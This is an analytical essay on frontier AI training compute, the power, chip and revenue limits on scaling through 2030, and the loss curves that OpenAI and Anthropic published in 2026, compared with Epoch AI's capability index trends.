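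These figures are mostly outside estimates, and about half of the notable models have none. Anthropic has now shown how wrong such estimates can be. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, many of them far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that this total includes reinforcement learning.

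In a reply to backslashN, Nesov cut several estimates. Nesov now guesses that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models on the equivalent of 25,000 H100s (Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024), down from 50,000. Nesov also lowered the expected compute of a large 2027 model from 6 × 10²⁷ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Part of that drop comes from the first figure assuming less precise arithmetic, which lets a chip do about twice as many operations per second. Nesov adds that the statement covers "most" models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

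The disclosure makes a shortage of text look less urgent, at least for Anthropic. By the square-root rule, a compute-optimal mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 30 to 45 trillion tokens, close to what Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout were trained on.

Physical limits don't seem to be what keeps most training runs small. A run of just under 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 25,000 H100s for about three months. At Nesov's estimate of $45,000 per chip, including buildings and networking, the hardware costs about $1.1 billion. If it lasts four years, one run uses up roughly $70 million of its value. According to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026. On these rough numbers, a single final training run of this size would account for less than 1% of that spending. The rest goes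 to serving customers, reinforcement learning, experiments and other runs.

Those uses compete with pretraining. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* examined this tradeoff for OpenAI when the company had around 500,000 AI chips. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly 50 times GPT-4's compute, would probably have occupied about half of them for three months, which Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, called "pretty irresponsible". The number of chips has grown since then, but so has the number of customers. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Emberson and Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

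### Power and chips through 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) examined whether compute for the largest training run could keep growing about fourfold each year, given limits on power, chips, data and latency. Latency matters because each training step has to wait for signals to pass through the model and between chips, so adding chips can't shorten a run indefinitely. Epoch AI concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. The Decoder, a technology news site, compared this growth with the 10,000-fold increase in compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

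Two years later, that forecast is still possible but no longer looks like the default outcome. It would require 210 times the training compute of GPT-6 Astra. Compute would reach that level in the summer of 2030 if it grew fourfold a year, and about a year later if it kept to the threefold annual growth seen since GPT-4.

Epoch AI considered power and chips the hardest limits. It expected a training run with a local power supply to have 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and a run spread across many sites to have 2 to 45. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*, expects the leading companies to have about 10 gigawatts each by the end of 2027 and guesses that they will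 use 3 of those to pretrain a 2028 model. If so, the single-site range that Epoch AI gave for 2030 will not limit anyone before 2028. After that, it is harder to judge whether power will be a limit. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* describes a later Epoch AI projection that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and 2 million chips.

Chip supply is the nearer limit. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. But the amount added each quarter has grown by a factor of only about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth in the total must eventually slow to match. Even this slower growth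 came partly from one large supplier. Broadcom doubled its shipments of computing power in Google's TPU chips in a single quarter, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while if they use a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so their combined share could grow at most three- to fivefold.

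Training compute has also grown because training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, since a developer that started later could use better chips and methods. If this trend continues, frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.1 times a year instead of 4.3, unless developers compensated with more chips.

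### Money and the slowdown after 2028

In 2025 Nesov combined these trends in the most detailed public case for a slowdown. Between 2022 and 2026, the raw computing power of a frontier training system grew about 160-fold, or 3.55 times a year. Better chips contributed about 1.4 times a year, and higher spending contributed most of the rest. Continuing at that pace would require a system costing about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered the first borderline plausible and the second unaffordable without a transformative commercial success. Once spending stops rising, growth falls to 1.4 times a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase expected between 2022 and 2028 would then take another 22 years.

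In Nesov's later, more detailed forecast, growth slows in stages. The forecast assumes 200 trillion unique tokens and three months of pretraining in low-precision arithmetic. Its figures predate Anthropic's disclosure, so its compute estimates may be several times too high.

| Model year | Power used for pretraining (GW) | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens wanted (trillions) | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
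| 2026 | 0.3 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 160 | 1 |
| 2027 | 1 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 350 | 1.3 |
| 2028 | 3 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 900 | 2.1 |
| 2029 | 5 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 1,800 | 2.9 |
| 2030 | 7 | 1 × 10²⁹ | 2,000 | 3.1 |
| 2031 | 11 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 3,000 | 3.9 |

Compute grows by a factor of 3.9 a year from 2026 to 2028 and 2.2 a year from 2028 to 2031. The data shortage grows too, but it slows progress gradually. The 2031 model has only a fifteenth of the tokens it could use, so Nesov makes it 3.9 times larger than would otherwise be best and trains it on the data 3.9 times. By Muennighoff's formula, repeating the data that many times loses little. With plentiful data, the 2028 model would have the equivalent of 30 times the 2026 model's compute, but Nesov guesses that the shortage reduces this to about 20 times. The next step, to 2031, is about two thirds as large on a logarithmic scale and takes three years instead of two,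 so progress from pretraining would be less than half as fast as before.

Readers of the first forecast questioned how sharp the slowdown would be. One argued that Nvidia's profit margins would shrink once spending levelled off, making chips cheaper, and that factories would continue to expand. They expected growth of about 1.56 times a year instead of 1.4. Nesov replied that eliminating the margins entirely would be a one-time gain, saving less than three of the 22 years. Another reader thought that a slowdown in compute by 2029 might not become obvious in AI progress until 2031 or 2032, because developers take time to learn how to use the compute they already have.

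Whether the slowdown happens at all depends largely on revenue, because Nesov's exception applies if an AI company earns something like a trillion dollars a year. That looks less remote now than it did in early 2025. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Of that, $65 billion was Anthropic's. If Anthropic's revenue tripled every year, it would reach a trillion dollars in early 2029, about when the money would be needed under Nesov's forecast. If it doubled every year, it would get there in mid-2030, and at 50% annual growth, in 2033.

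Nobody has a good basis for choosing among these rates. You and Bye say that such growth would ordinarily slow as companies approach the size of the world's largest firms, and that the recent surge may reflect coding agents crossing a threshold of usefulness, much as ChatGPT did in 2022. But they also note that growth sped up in 2026 from an already record-breaking level. Revenue also depends on how good the models are, so a disappointing generation could cut the funding for the next, while a very useful one could pay for it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons growth might depart from its trend before 2030, along with tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research itself.

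### How a delay can turn into a step

A limit on inputs that holds for a while and then disappears can make progress uneven, although such limits usually count as evidence for slower progress. Suppose a developer's compute grows fourfold each year, but for two years it can't use more than its original amount in a single training run. When the limit is lifted, the next model can use 16 times as much compute as the last.

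Computer memory was one such obstacle. A model can write text quickly only if its parameters fit in the memory of a few tightly connected groups of chips. Nesov estimates that the servers of 2024 could hold models with about 1.1 trillion total parameters in this way, while the compute available for pretraining would have suited a mixture of experts with 4.2 trillion. Nvidia's next generation of server racks raised the limit to about 27 trillion, so models could catch up with the compute that companies already had. Companies could exceed the limit by accepting slow and expensive output or by spreading a model over more machines, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did. But the limit gave them a reason to hold back on size for a time, and the disappointing large runs of 2024 and 2025 fell in the same period. Nesov expects memory to allow another large increase in 2028.

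The 16-fold step is not a jump by the AI Impacts measure, because it only returns the developer to its old trend. It would still surprise anyone who had expected the flat years to continue, and it would leave them less time to prepare.

A developer could make a larger step by changing how it divides its chips. Nesov estimates that Anthropic will have about 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026. One gigawatt of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in three months of standard-precision training, some 30 times the ceiling McCandlish gave for most of the year's Claude models. At the rate the largest runs have grown since GPT-4, a 30-fold increase takes about three years. Anthropic has voluntarily postponed one large pretraining run to January 2027 to slow the frontier. In the reply to backslashN, Nesov guesses that this run will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, half of what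 one gigawatt could perform in three months. Even a run of that size could need 120 to 170 trillion tokens, so a developer that suddenly lifted its own limit on compute could soon run short of text.

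## The loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic

Outsiders long had no way to check whether the best models still followed the scaling curves, because the companies that trained them kept their losses secret. From late 2024 to late 2026, most people judged how well pretraining was still working from leaks, product releases and researchers' remarks. Then OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss records within two weeks of each other.

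### Reports of a wall

In November 2024 the news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some employees reportedly found it no more reliable than GPT-4 at coding. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic a few days later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on social media that there was no wall. In December The Wall Street Journal reported that at least two large training runs for OpenAI's project had run into problems.

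Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company, gave the best-known argument for a limit in a talk that December. He said that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet, so the field had reached "peak data" and pretraining as people knew it would end. His argument was about the inputs to pretraining, and he expected progress to continue by other means, such as synthetic data and more computation when a model answers.

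OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was the company's largest model at the time and cost developers 15 to 30 times as much per token as GPT-4o. OpenAI removed it from its developer service within five months. Late in 2025 SemiAnalysis, a chip and data-centre research firm, said that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a widely deployed frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024. GPT-4.5 is consistent with that claim because OpenAI finished it but never made it a main product.

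So outsiders knew that a very large model had disappointed people and cost too much to serve, and they had one firm's word that other runs had failed. They had to infer the reasons. Loss might have stopped following its curve, or it might have followed the curve while the added ability wasn't worth the price. Engineers might also have had trouble running so many chips together. All three would have led to much the same headlines, but only the first would have meant that the scaling laws had broken.

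The team that built GPT-4.5 tracked the model's loss, which the public could not see. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the team thought of pretraining as compression and trusted loss on unseen data more than benchmark scores. It also believed that small improvements in loss could bring disproportionately large changes in behaviour.

### OpenAI's thirteen models

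On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, in order to argue that developers should use loss to set shared safety limits. Pachocki acknowledged in the post that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

OpenAI measured all the models on the same set of code, taken from its own codebase and held out of training. Private code works well for this because a model can't have learned it from the web. The company had used its code the same way in 2023 to forecast GPT-4's loss from smaller models.

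The table gives eight of the losses. Those for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the others come from 凤凰网. The last column converts each loss into the size of the file that an ideal compressor would produce using the model's predictions. The compressor uses one bit for a token that the model gave a probability of one half, two bits for a token it gave one quarter, and so on, so a lower loss means a smaller file.

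| Model | Date | Loss | Size of a million tokens of this code, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | about 0.99 | 179 kB |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 164 kB |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 163 kB |
| o1 | late 2024 | 0.904 | 163 kB |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 158 kB |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 163 kB |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 137 kB |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 132 kB |

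These differences look small because they are averages per token. Over a 100-token passage, GPT-4's total loss is 91 and GPT-6.2 Astra's is 76.1, so the newer model typically gives the correct passage about three million times the probability that GPT-4 does.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5 reached about the same loss as GPT-4.5. Apart from GPT-4.5, most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 must then have come from post-training and reasoning models.

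GPT-4.5 is the most informative data point for judging the reports that pretraining had hit a wall. Its loss was 0.028 below GPT-4o's and well below that of every OpenAI model released around the same time, including o3, which came out two months later. It was the best predictor OpenAI had released by then, though newspapers treated it as evidence that pretraining had stopped working. People were disappointed by how little ability the lower loss added for the model's price.

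The flat stretch is also weaker evidence of a limit than the number of models in it suggests, because several of them may come from one pretraining run. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimals, and o3 differs by only 0.002, as one would expect if OpenAI had applied new post-training to the same or nearly the same base model. A company's loss could stay flat because it kept trying to lower it and failed, or because it put its effort elsewhere. Raschka argued during 2025 that pretraining was merely boring, not plateauing, while reinforcement learning got the attention, and counts OpenAI's record as support.

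### A sevenfold change of pace

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026 to the losses of the released models, excluding OpenAI's unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that month and about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one draws the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

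The ratio is fragile because the earlier slope is close to zero. From GPT-4 to o3, loss fell by only 0.008 in 25 months, and the 2026 slope is about 40 times as steep. If we instead track the best model so far, the line from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5 falls by 0.051 a year, and the 2026 slope is only three times as steep. All of these calculations use the same few points.

By the years-of-progress measure, nine months at seven times the old pace equal a little over five years of earlier progress. Subtracting the nine months that actually passed leaves OpenAI about 4.6 years ahead of its old trend. The lead would be 2.3 years with METR's lowest ratio and 6.8 years with its highest.

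No single model made a jump by AI Impacts' standard, which requires at least ten years of progress in one step. Even the total fall in loss from o3 to the unreleased model, spread over several models and more than a year and a half, is 0.170, or 7.7 years of progress at METR's earlier rate. The 2026 fall is therefore better described as a trend break than as a jump, though nine months of results from a handful of models can't establish that the new pace will last.

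Release dates distort the chart somewhat. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and the chart plots unreleased models at their evaluation dates. If OpenAI shortened the wait between training and release during 2026, the models would look closer together in time than the research behind them was. If the wait shrank by three months between February and November, for example, progress that took twelve months would appear to have taken nine. Correcting for this would reduce the slope by a quarter, but it would still be more than five times the old slope.

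### What scaling laws would have predicted

Standard scaling laws do not predict such a change. If compute grows by the same factor every year, a power law removes the same fraction of the avoidable loss every year, so each fall is smaller than the last, as in the Chinchilla table. A forecaster using these laws would have predicted that OpenAI's curve would flatten, so even a straight line would have been better than expected.

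Relative to this expectation, the pace increased more than sevenfold. If this code has an irreducible loss of 0.6, then before 2026 OpenAI was removing about 7% of its avoidable loss each year, and afterwards it did so at ten times that rate.

Part of the surprise comes from not knowing the floor. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said when GPT-4.5 came out that it had used roughly ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. Liu and Gore's exponent of one sixth implies that ten times the compute removes about a third of the avoidable loss. If the fall of 0.034 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was a third of what remained, the floor would be about 0.80. A forecaster who did this calculation in 2025 could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI had little avoidable loss left to remove. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is below that estimate, so at least one of the assumptions was wrong. Either GPT-4.5 got less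 out of its compute than it should have, or OpenAI later found better methods, or loss on code falls along a different curve.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much effective compute OpenAI gained. Effective compute counts a better method as additional hardware, so a method that halves the compute needed to reach a given loss doubles effective compute.

| Assumed floor | Avoidable loss, o3 | Avoidable loss, GPT-6.2 Astra | Increase in effective compute |
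|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.502 | 0.361 | 7 times |
| 0.50 | 0.402 | 0.261 | 13 times |
| 0.60 | 0.302 | 0.161 | 44 times |
| 0.65 | 0.252 | 0.111 | 140 times |

Pachocki evidently believes the floor is below 0.68, since he expects in the post that OpenAI's models will enter the range between 0.68 and 0.70. For floors below 0.68, the required gain still varies by a factor of 20 depending on the exact floor, which is unknown. All the values in the table are large, but none is implausible for a company that had been holding back.

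### Catching up, scaling up and better methods

gw gives the most detailed explanation of the break, and thinks it mostly fits public information. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That date is close to where METR's two lines meet. Citing SemiAnalysis, gw says OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for the two years before. During that time its researchers kept finding improvements and its data centres kept growing, but neither had much effect on its released models.

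On gw's reading of OpenAI's chart, five or six months passed between Spud and the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest runs take three or four months. OpenAI would have had time to fix its problems, apply the saved-up research, and then use its spare computing power for a few progressively larger runs, which may have overlapped. This sequence would not require an unusual discovery in 2026. gw criticises METR for leaving this sequence out of the analysis and calls the main plot "clickbaity".

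Suppose OpenAI's compute for one run could have grown threefold a year, about the rate at which the record has grown since GPT-4, and better methods were worth another threefold a year. Two years of both would multiply effective compute by 81. According to the table, that is enough to explain the fall in loss if the floor is 0.6 or a little higher.

How far OpenAI had moved ahead of its old path depends on which model the path starts from. The line from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4.5, extended to November 2026, reaches a loss of 0.787. GPT-6.2 Astra was about six months ahead of that line, so by this measure OpenAI had almost exactly returned to its old path. The line from GPT-4 through GPT-4.5 falls only to 0.845 by the same date, which puts GPT-6.2 Astra nearly five years ahead. The estimates differ because only the first counts the drop of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as part of the normal pace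 of progress. Those two models came out four months apart but differed greatly in size, so the drop reflects their difference in scale more than four months of research.

Larger training runs must be part of any explanation for the fall in loss. GPT-6 Astra used an estimated 45 times GPT-4's compute, including fine-tuning. If GPT-6.2 Astra used about as much, and o3's base model used about as much as GPT-4, the extra compute alone could explain the whole fall for any floor up to about 0.6. But GPT-4.5 doesn't fit this explanation. With a floor of 0.6, using ten times GPT-4's compute should have lowered its loss to about 0.81, but its loss was 0.876. So something besides compute improved between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, even if it was only OpenAI's ability to make a large run work properly.

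It is much harder to tell whether OpenAI was also coming up with new ideas faster, because a backlog of two years' ideas would lower the curve in the same way as a sudden burst of new ones. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute in place of dates. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the earlier ones, OpenAI would mainly have scaled up. If they lay below it, the distance would measure how much its methods had improved, though not when its researchers had thought of them.

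### Could the measurement be at fault?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University who has written about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admitted it had little held-out data to test on.

A small test set makes each measured loss less precise. If the set had only 100,000 tokens, and the loss on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 2, the average loss would have a standard error of about 0.006, or perhaps two or three times that, because tokens in the same file resemble each other. An error of that size would make the difference between GPT-4o and o3 meaningless. But it could hardly explain the fall of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, particularly since every model was tested on the same tokens and would share much of the error.

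The change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have distorted the flat part of the curve. If the newer tokenizer splits OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens and nobody corrected for it, GPT-4o's loss in GPT-4's units would be 0.859 instead of 0.904. Much of the apparent plateau would then be a fall in loss hidden by the change of units, and the 2026 break would look less dramatic. A new tokenizer could have produced the 2026 fall only if it used nearly a fifth more tokens for the same code, and OpenAI's 2024 change went in the other direction.

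Contamination means that test material is in the training data. A model that otherwise predicted the test code only as well as o3 did would need to have memorised about a sixth of it to reach GPT-6.2 Astra's loss. OpenAI chose the set because it was private, so letting in that much would be a serious mistake. It is easier to imagine a subtler form of contamination, in which OpenAI's own models wrote some of the test code. Later models trained on similar output might then predict that code unusually well without having been trained on any of it.

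Ord's more specific objection is that recent models train on more code, so a test made of code favours them. On this view, the models did get better at predicting code, but the curve exaggerates their improvement at predicting text in general. Only Ivanov checks this directly. Across the base models of 19 open-weight reasoning models, losses on different mixtures of web text, code and miscellaneous data correlated strongly with one another, and the choice of mixture made little difference to the relationship between loss and capability. All the text was newer than the models' training data, so they could not simply have memorised it.

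This is reassuring but not conclusive. Each of Ivanov's mixtures combined three datasets, and losses on single datasets did not always correlate as well. OpenAI's test uses a single dataset from a single company. Even if losses correlate across models, loss on code could still fall somewhat faster over time than loss on everything else. OpenAI could answer the objection by publishing the same models' losses on recent prose.

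Training choices can also change the measured loss. Kaplan's examples, according to 凤凰网, are how a developer lowers the learning rate at the end of a run, whether it adds other training objectives, and how closely the test's format resembles the training data. A developer could use any of these to make loss look worse without weakening the finished product. Kaplan raises this as an objection to using loss as a legal or voluntary limit, since customers don't pay for low loss and a developer would give up almost nothing by inflating it. OpenAI had no such motive before it proposed a limit. Still, if it had prepared some of its earlier base models mainly for reinforcement learning, their losses could understate how good they were, and the later fall in loss would partly reflect a change in training practice.

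Together, these faults could plausibly change METR's ratio by about a factor of two. Correcting for the tokenizer would probably shrink it, as would correcting for more code in training. The faults are very unlikely to have produced the whole break, because they would all have to push in the same direction and begin in the same month.

### Anthropic's steadier curve

Kaplan answered OpenAI's post on 4 December 2026 by publishing Anthropic's own curve, which is independent evidence. The values below come from 凤凰网's report.

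| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 | September 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased models | August, September and November 2026 | 0.238, 0.231, 0.225 |

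Claude 1's loss is about a third of GPT-4's, but the gap doesn't show which model is better. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan saying that the heights of the curves can't be compared, because each company tests on its own code and in its own units. Different units alone can produce a gap this large. If tokens average three characters, a loss of 0.9 per token equals 0.3 per character. The code also matters, because a codebase full of repeated boilerplate is easier for every model to predict.

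oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's advice as comparing only the slopes. Even that requires care. Suppose two models are equally good on two codebases, and both then halve their avoidable loss. On a codebase with a floor of 0.6, loss might fall from 0.90 to 0.75, or 17%. On another with a floor of 0.1, it might fall from 0.30 to 0.20, or 33%. The same improvement looks twice as large on the second codebase, in percentage terms. The safest comparison is between each company's pace in one period and its own pace in another.

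OpenAI and Anthropic are easy to compare by date because both released models in March 2023 and February 2025, and each had an unreleased model in November 2026.

| Company | March 2023 | February 2025 | November 2026 | Change in yearly pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.91 | 0.876 | 0.732 | 4.6 times faster |
| Anthropic | 0.313 | 0.279 | 0.225 | 1.7 times faster |

Anthropic sped up much less than OpenAI did, even though this comparison makes OpenAI's earlier record look better than it was by using GPT-4.5. OpenAI's other models of that period had higher losses.

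The data for 2026 alone show a similar pattern. Anthropic's loss fell by 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview. It then fell at a rate of 0.031 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, or 0.043 a year measured to the November model. These are about one and a half times and twice the earlier rate, but they cover only five and seven months. The last step, from Fable 5.2 to the November model, lowered loss by 0.012, or about seven months of progress at the earlier rate. 凤凰网 compares this drop to the whole fall from mid-2024 to mid-2025.

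METR updated its analysis after Kaplan's post. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

That difference supports gw's explanation. If pretraining had stalled across the field in 2024 and 2025, Anthropic's progress should have stalled too. Its loss stayed at 0.279 for three releases, which may have shared one base model, but by April 2026 it was back on its earlier trend. The long plateau looks particular to OpenAI, and a company that caused its own plateau has more lost progress to recover. Anthropic also reduced its loss without enormous training runs, since most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

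Catching up doesn't explain everything, because Anthropic had less to catch up on and still sped up. Its curve suggests that the underlying pace of pretraining may have risen by a factor of 1.5 to 2, and OpenAI's catching up would account for the rest of its sevenfold change. This split is a guess from two short records. Anthropic's figures are also weak evidence against Ord's objection, because Anthropic, like OpenAI, tests on code. If both developers put more code into their training data in 2026, both curves would steepen for that reason alone.

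Google could add a third series, and Mowshowitz has called on it and other developers to publish theirs, ideally in a form that allows comparison across companies. Until then, OpenAI's next few models offer the best test. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year from GPT-6.2 Astra's level, OpenAI will release a model at 0.70 around April 2027. At the pace of 2022 to 2025, that would take until the second half of 2029. The unreleased model at 0.732 is already almost halfway from Astra's level to 0.70, which is consistent with either a lasting change of pace or a backlog that OpenAI has not yet used up. The two explanations can be told apart only later, because a backlog would eventually run out and loss would then fall more slowly, even as OpenAI continued to enlarge its runs.

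## Whether measured capabilities jumped when loss did

OpenAI's loss hardly changed from 2023 to 2025 and then fell about seven times faster in 2026, by Cotra and Denain's fit. If lower loss makes models more capable, one might expect capability tests to show a similar break. Broad measures of capability instead began rising faster in 2024, while OpenAI's loss was flat, and kept roughly the same pace in 2026. But in 2026 models also began solving famous open problems in mathematics, which looks much more like a jump.

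### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because early models score near zero on it and later ones score near 100%. Epoch AI gets around this by combining many benchmarks and estimating two things together: how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is. It assumes that a model with capability C scores

σ(a · (C − D))

on a benchmark of difficulty D. Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve, and a sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Epoch AI then fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

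Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and a steepness of 0.1. A model with a capability of 130 scores 50%, one at 150 scores 88%, and one at 170 scores 98%. The benchmark barely separates the last two, but they would score 27% and 73% on a newer benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and the same steepness. Because some models take both tests, Epoch AI can place all the models on one scale, including those that never took the same test.

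The index therefore measures broad ability. If a model improves sharply at one skill and at the usual pace elsewhere, its score rises only a little more than usual.

### A break while loss was flat

Epoch AI fitted one line to the ten record-setting non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the thirteen record-setting reasoning models from o1-mini (September 2024) to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). The non-reasoning line rose 6 points a year and the reasoning line rose 14.

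In mid-September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the old line was at about 132.6. That gap equals about nine months of progress at the old pace, so the trend break came with a small jump. By June 2026, the frontier was about 18 points above an extension of the old line, or almost three years ahead of it.

OpenAI set most of the records in the second series with base models that predicted text about as well as GPT-4. The table lists the losses of OpenAI's models alongside Epoch AI's scores.

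| Model | Release | Loss | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 147.1 |

GPT-4o and o3 are the clearest comparison, because their losses are nearly identical but their scores are 18 points apart. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives scores of 127 and 149, a gap of 22, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Even an 18-point gain would have taken almost three years at the pace of the non-reasoning models, but OpenAI achieved it in eleven months.

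Reinforcement learning can improve a model's capabilities with little change in loss because it teaches the model to try an approach, check the result and start again if it fails. None of that requires the model to get better at predicting the next token of text written by others. According to Techkoll, Kaplan reports the same pattern at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on the ECI and almost no change in loss.

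Reinforcement learning probably doesn't account for all 18 points. Within the same few months, developers also began giving models far more computing power to answer each question, and the models began writing out their reasoning. Lower loss probably helps too. GPT-4.5 wrote no long reasoning and still scored 9 points above GPT-4o. But GPT-4.1, a much cheaper model that OpenAI released two months later, matched GPT-4.5's score almost exactly, so there must be other ways to gain some of those 9 points.

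Capability sped up before loss did at Anthropic as well as at OpenAI. nostalgebraist notes that the 2024 break in the overall frontier was a break in OpenAI's progress, and that Anthropic's came only in late 2025. Epoch AI's scores are roughly consistent with this. Anthropic gained about 12 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and about 22 points a year from then to Fable 5. nostalgebraist suspects the reason is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. Anthropic's loss was still close to its old trend in April 2026.

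### Testing for acceleration

Nearly any rising series seems to bend somewhere, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) judged curves by how well they predicted scores left out of the fit. The eight curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early part of each series, measured its errors over the next six months of releases, then added one more AI model to the data and repeated the process.

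They did this for four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index they built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another from WeirdML V2, which asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual problems. On the first three, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

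Several smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well, though, and a smooth curve contains no jump. Even with good data on dozens of models, the researchers could establish that progress had sped up, but not exactly how.

When companies release models more often, a given period contains more records, which can make progress look faster when it isn't. The researchers also checked for this error by filling in daily values between releases, and the result held up.

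Scores on the WeirdML V2 test did not accelerate, and a single straight line fit them best. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools, unlike the settings in which developers have lately trained them. The researchers also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so they might have missed a modest break in the trend.

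I would give this exception more weight than one measure in four might suggest, because the other three overlap heavily. They concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer and reinforcement learning works best, so their speeding up together is closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

### METR's time horizons

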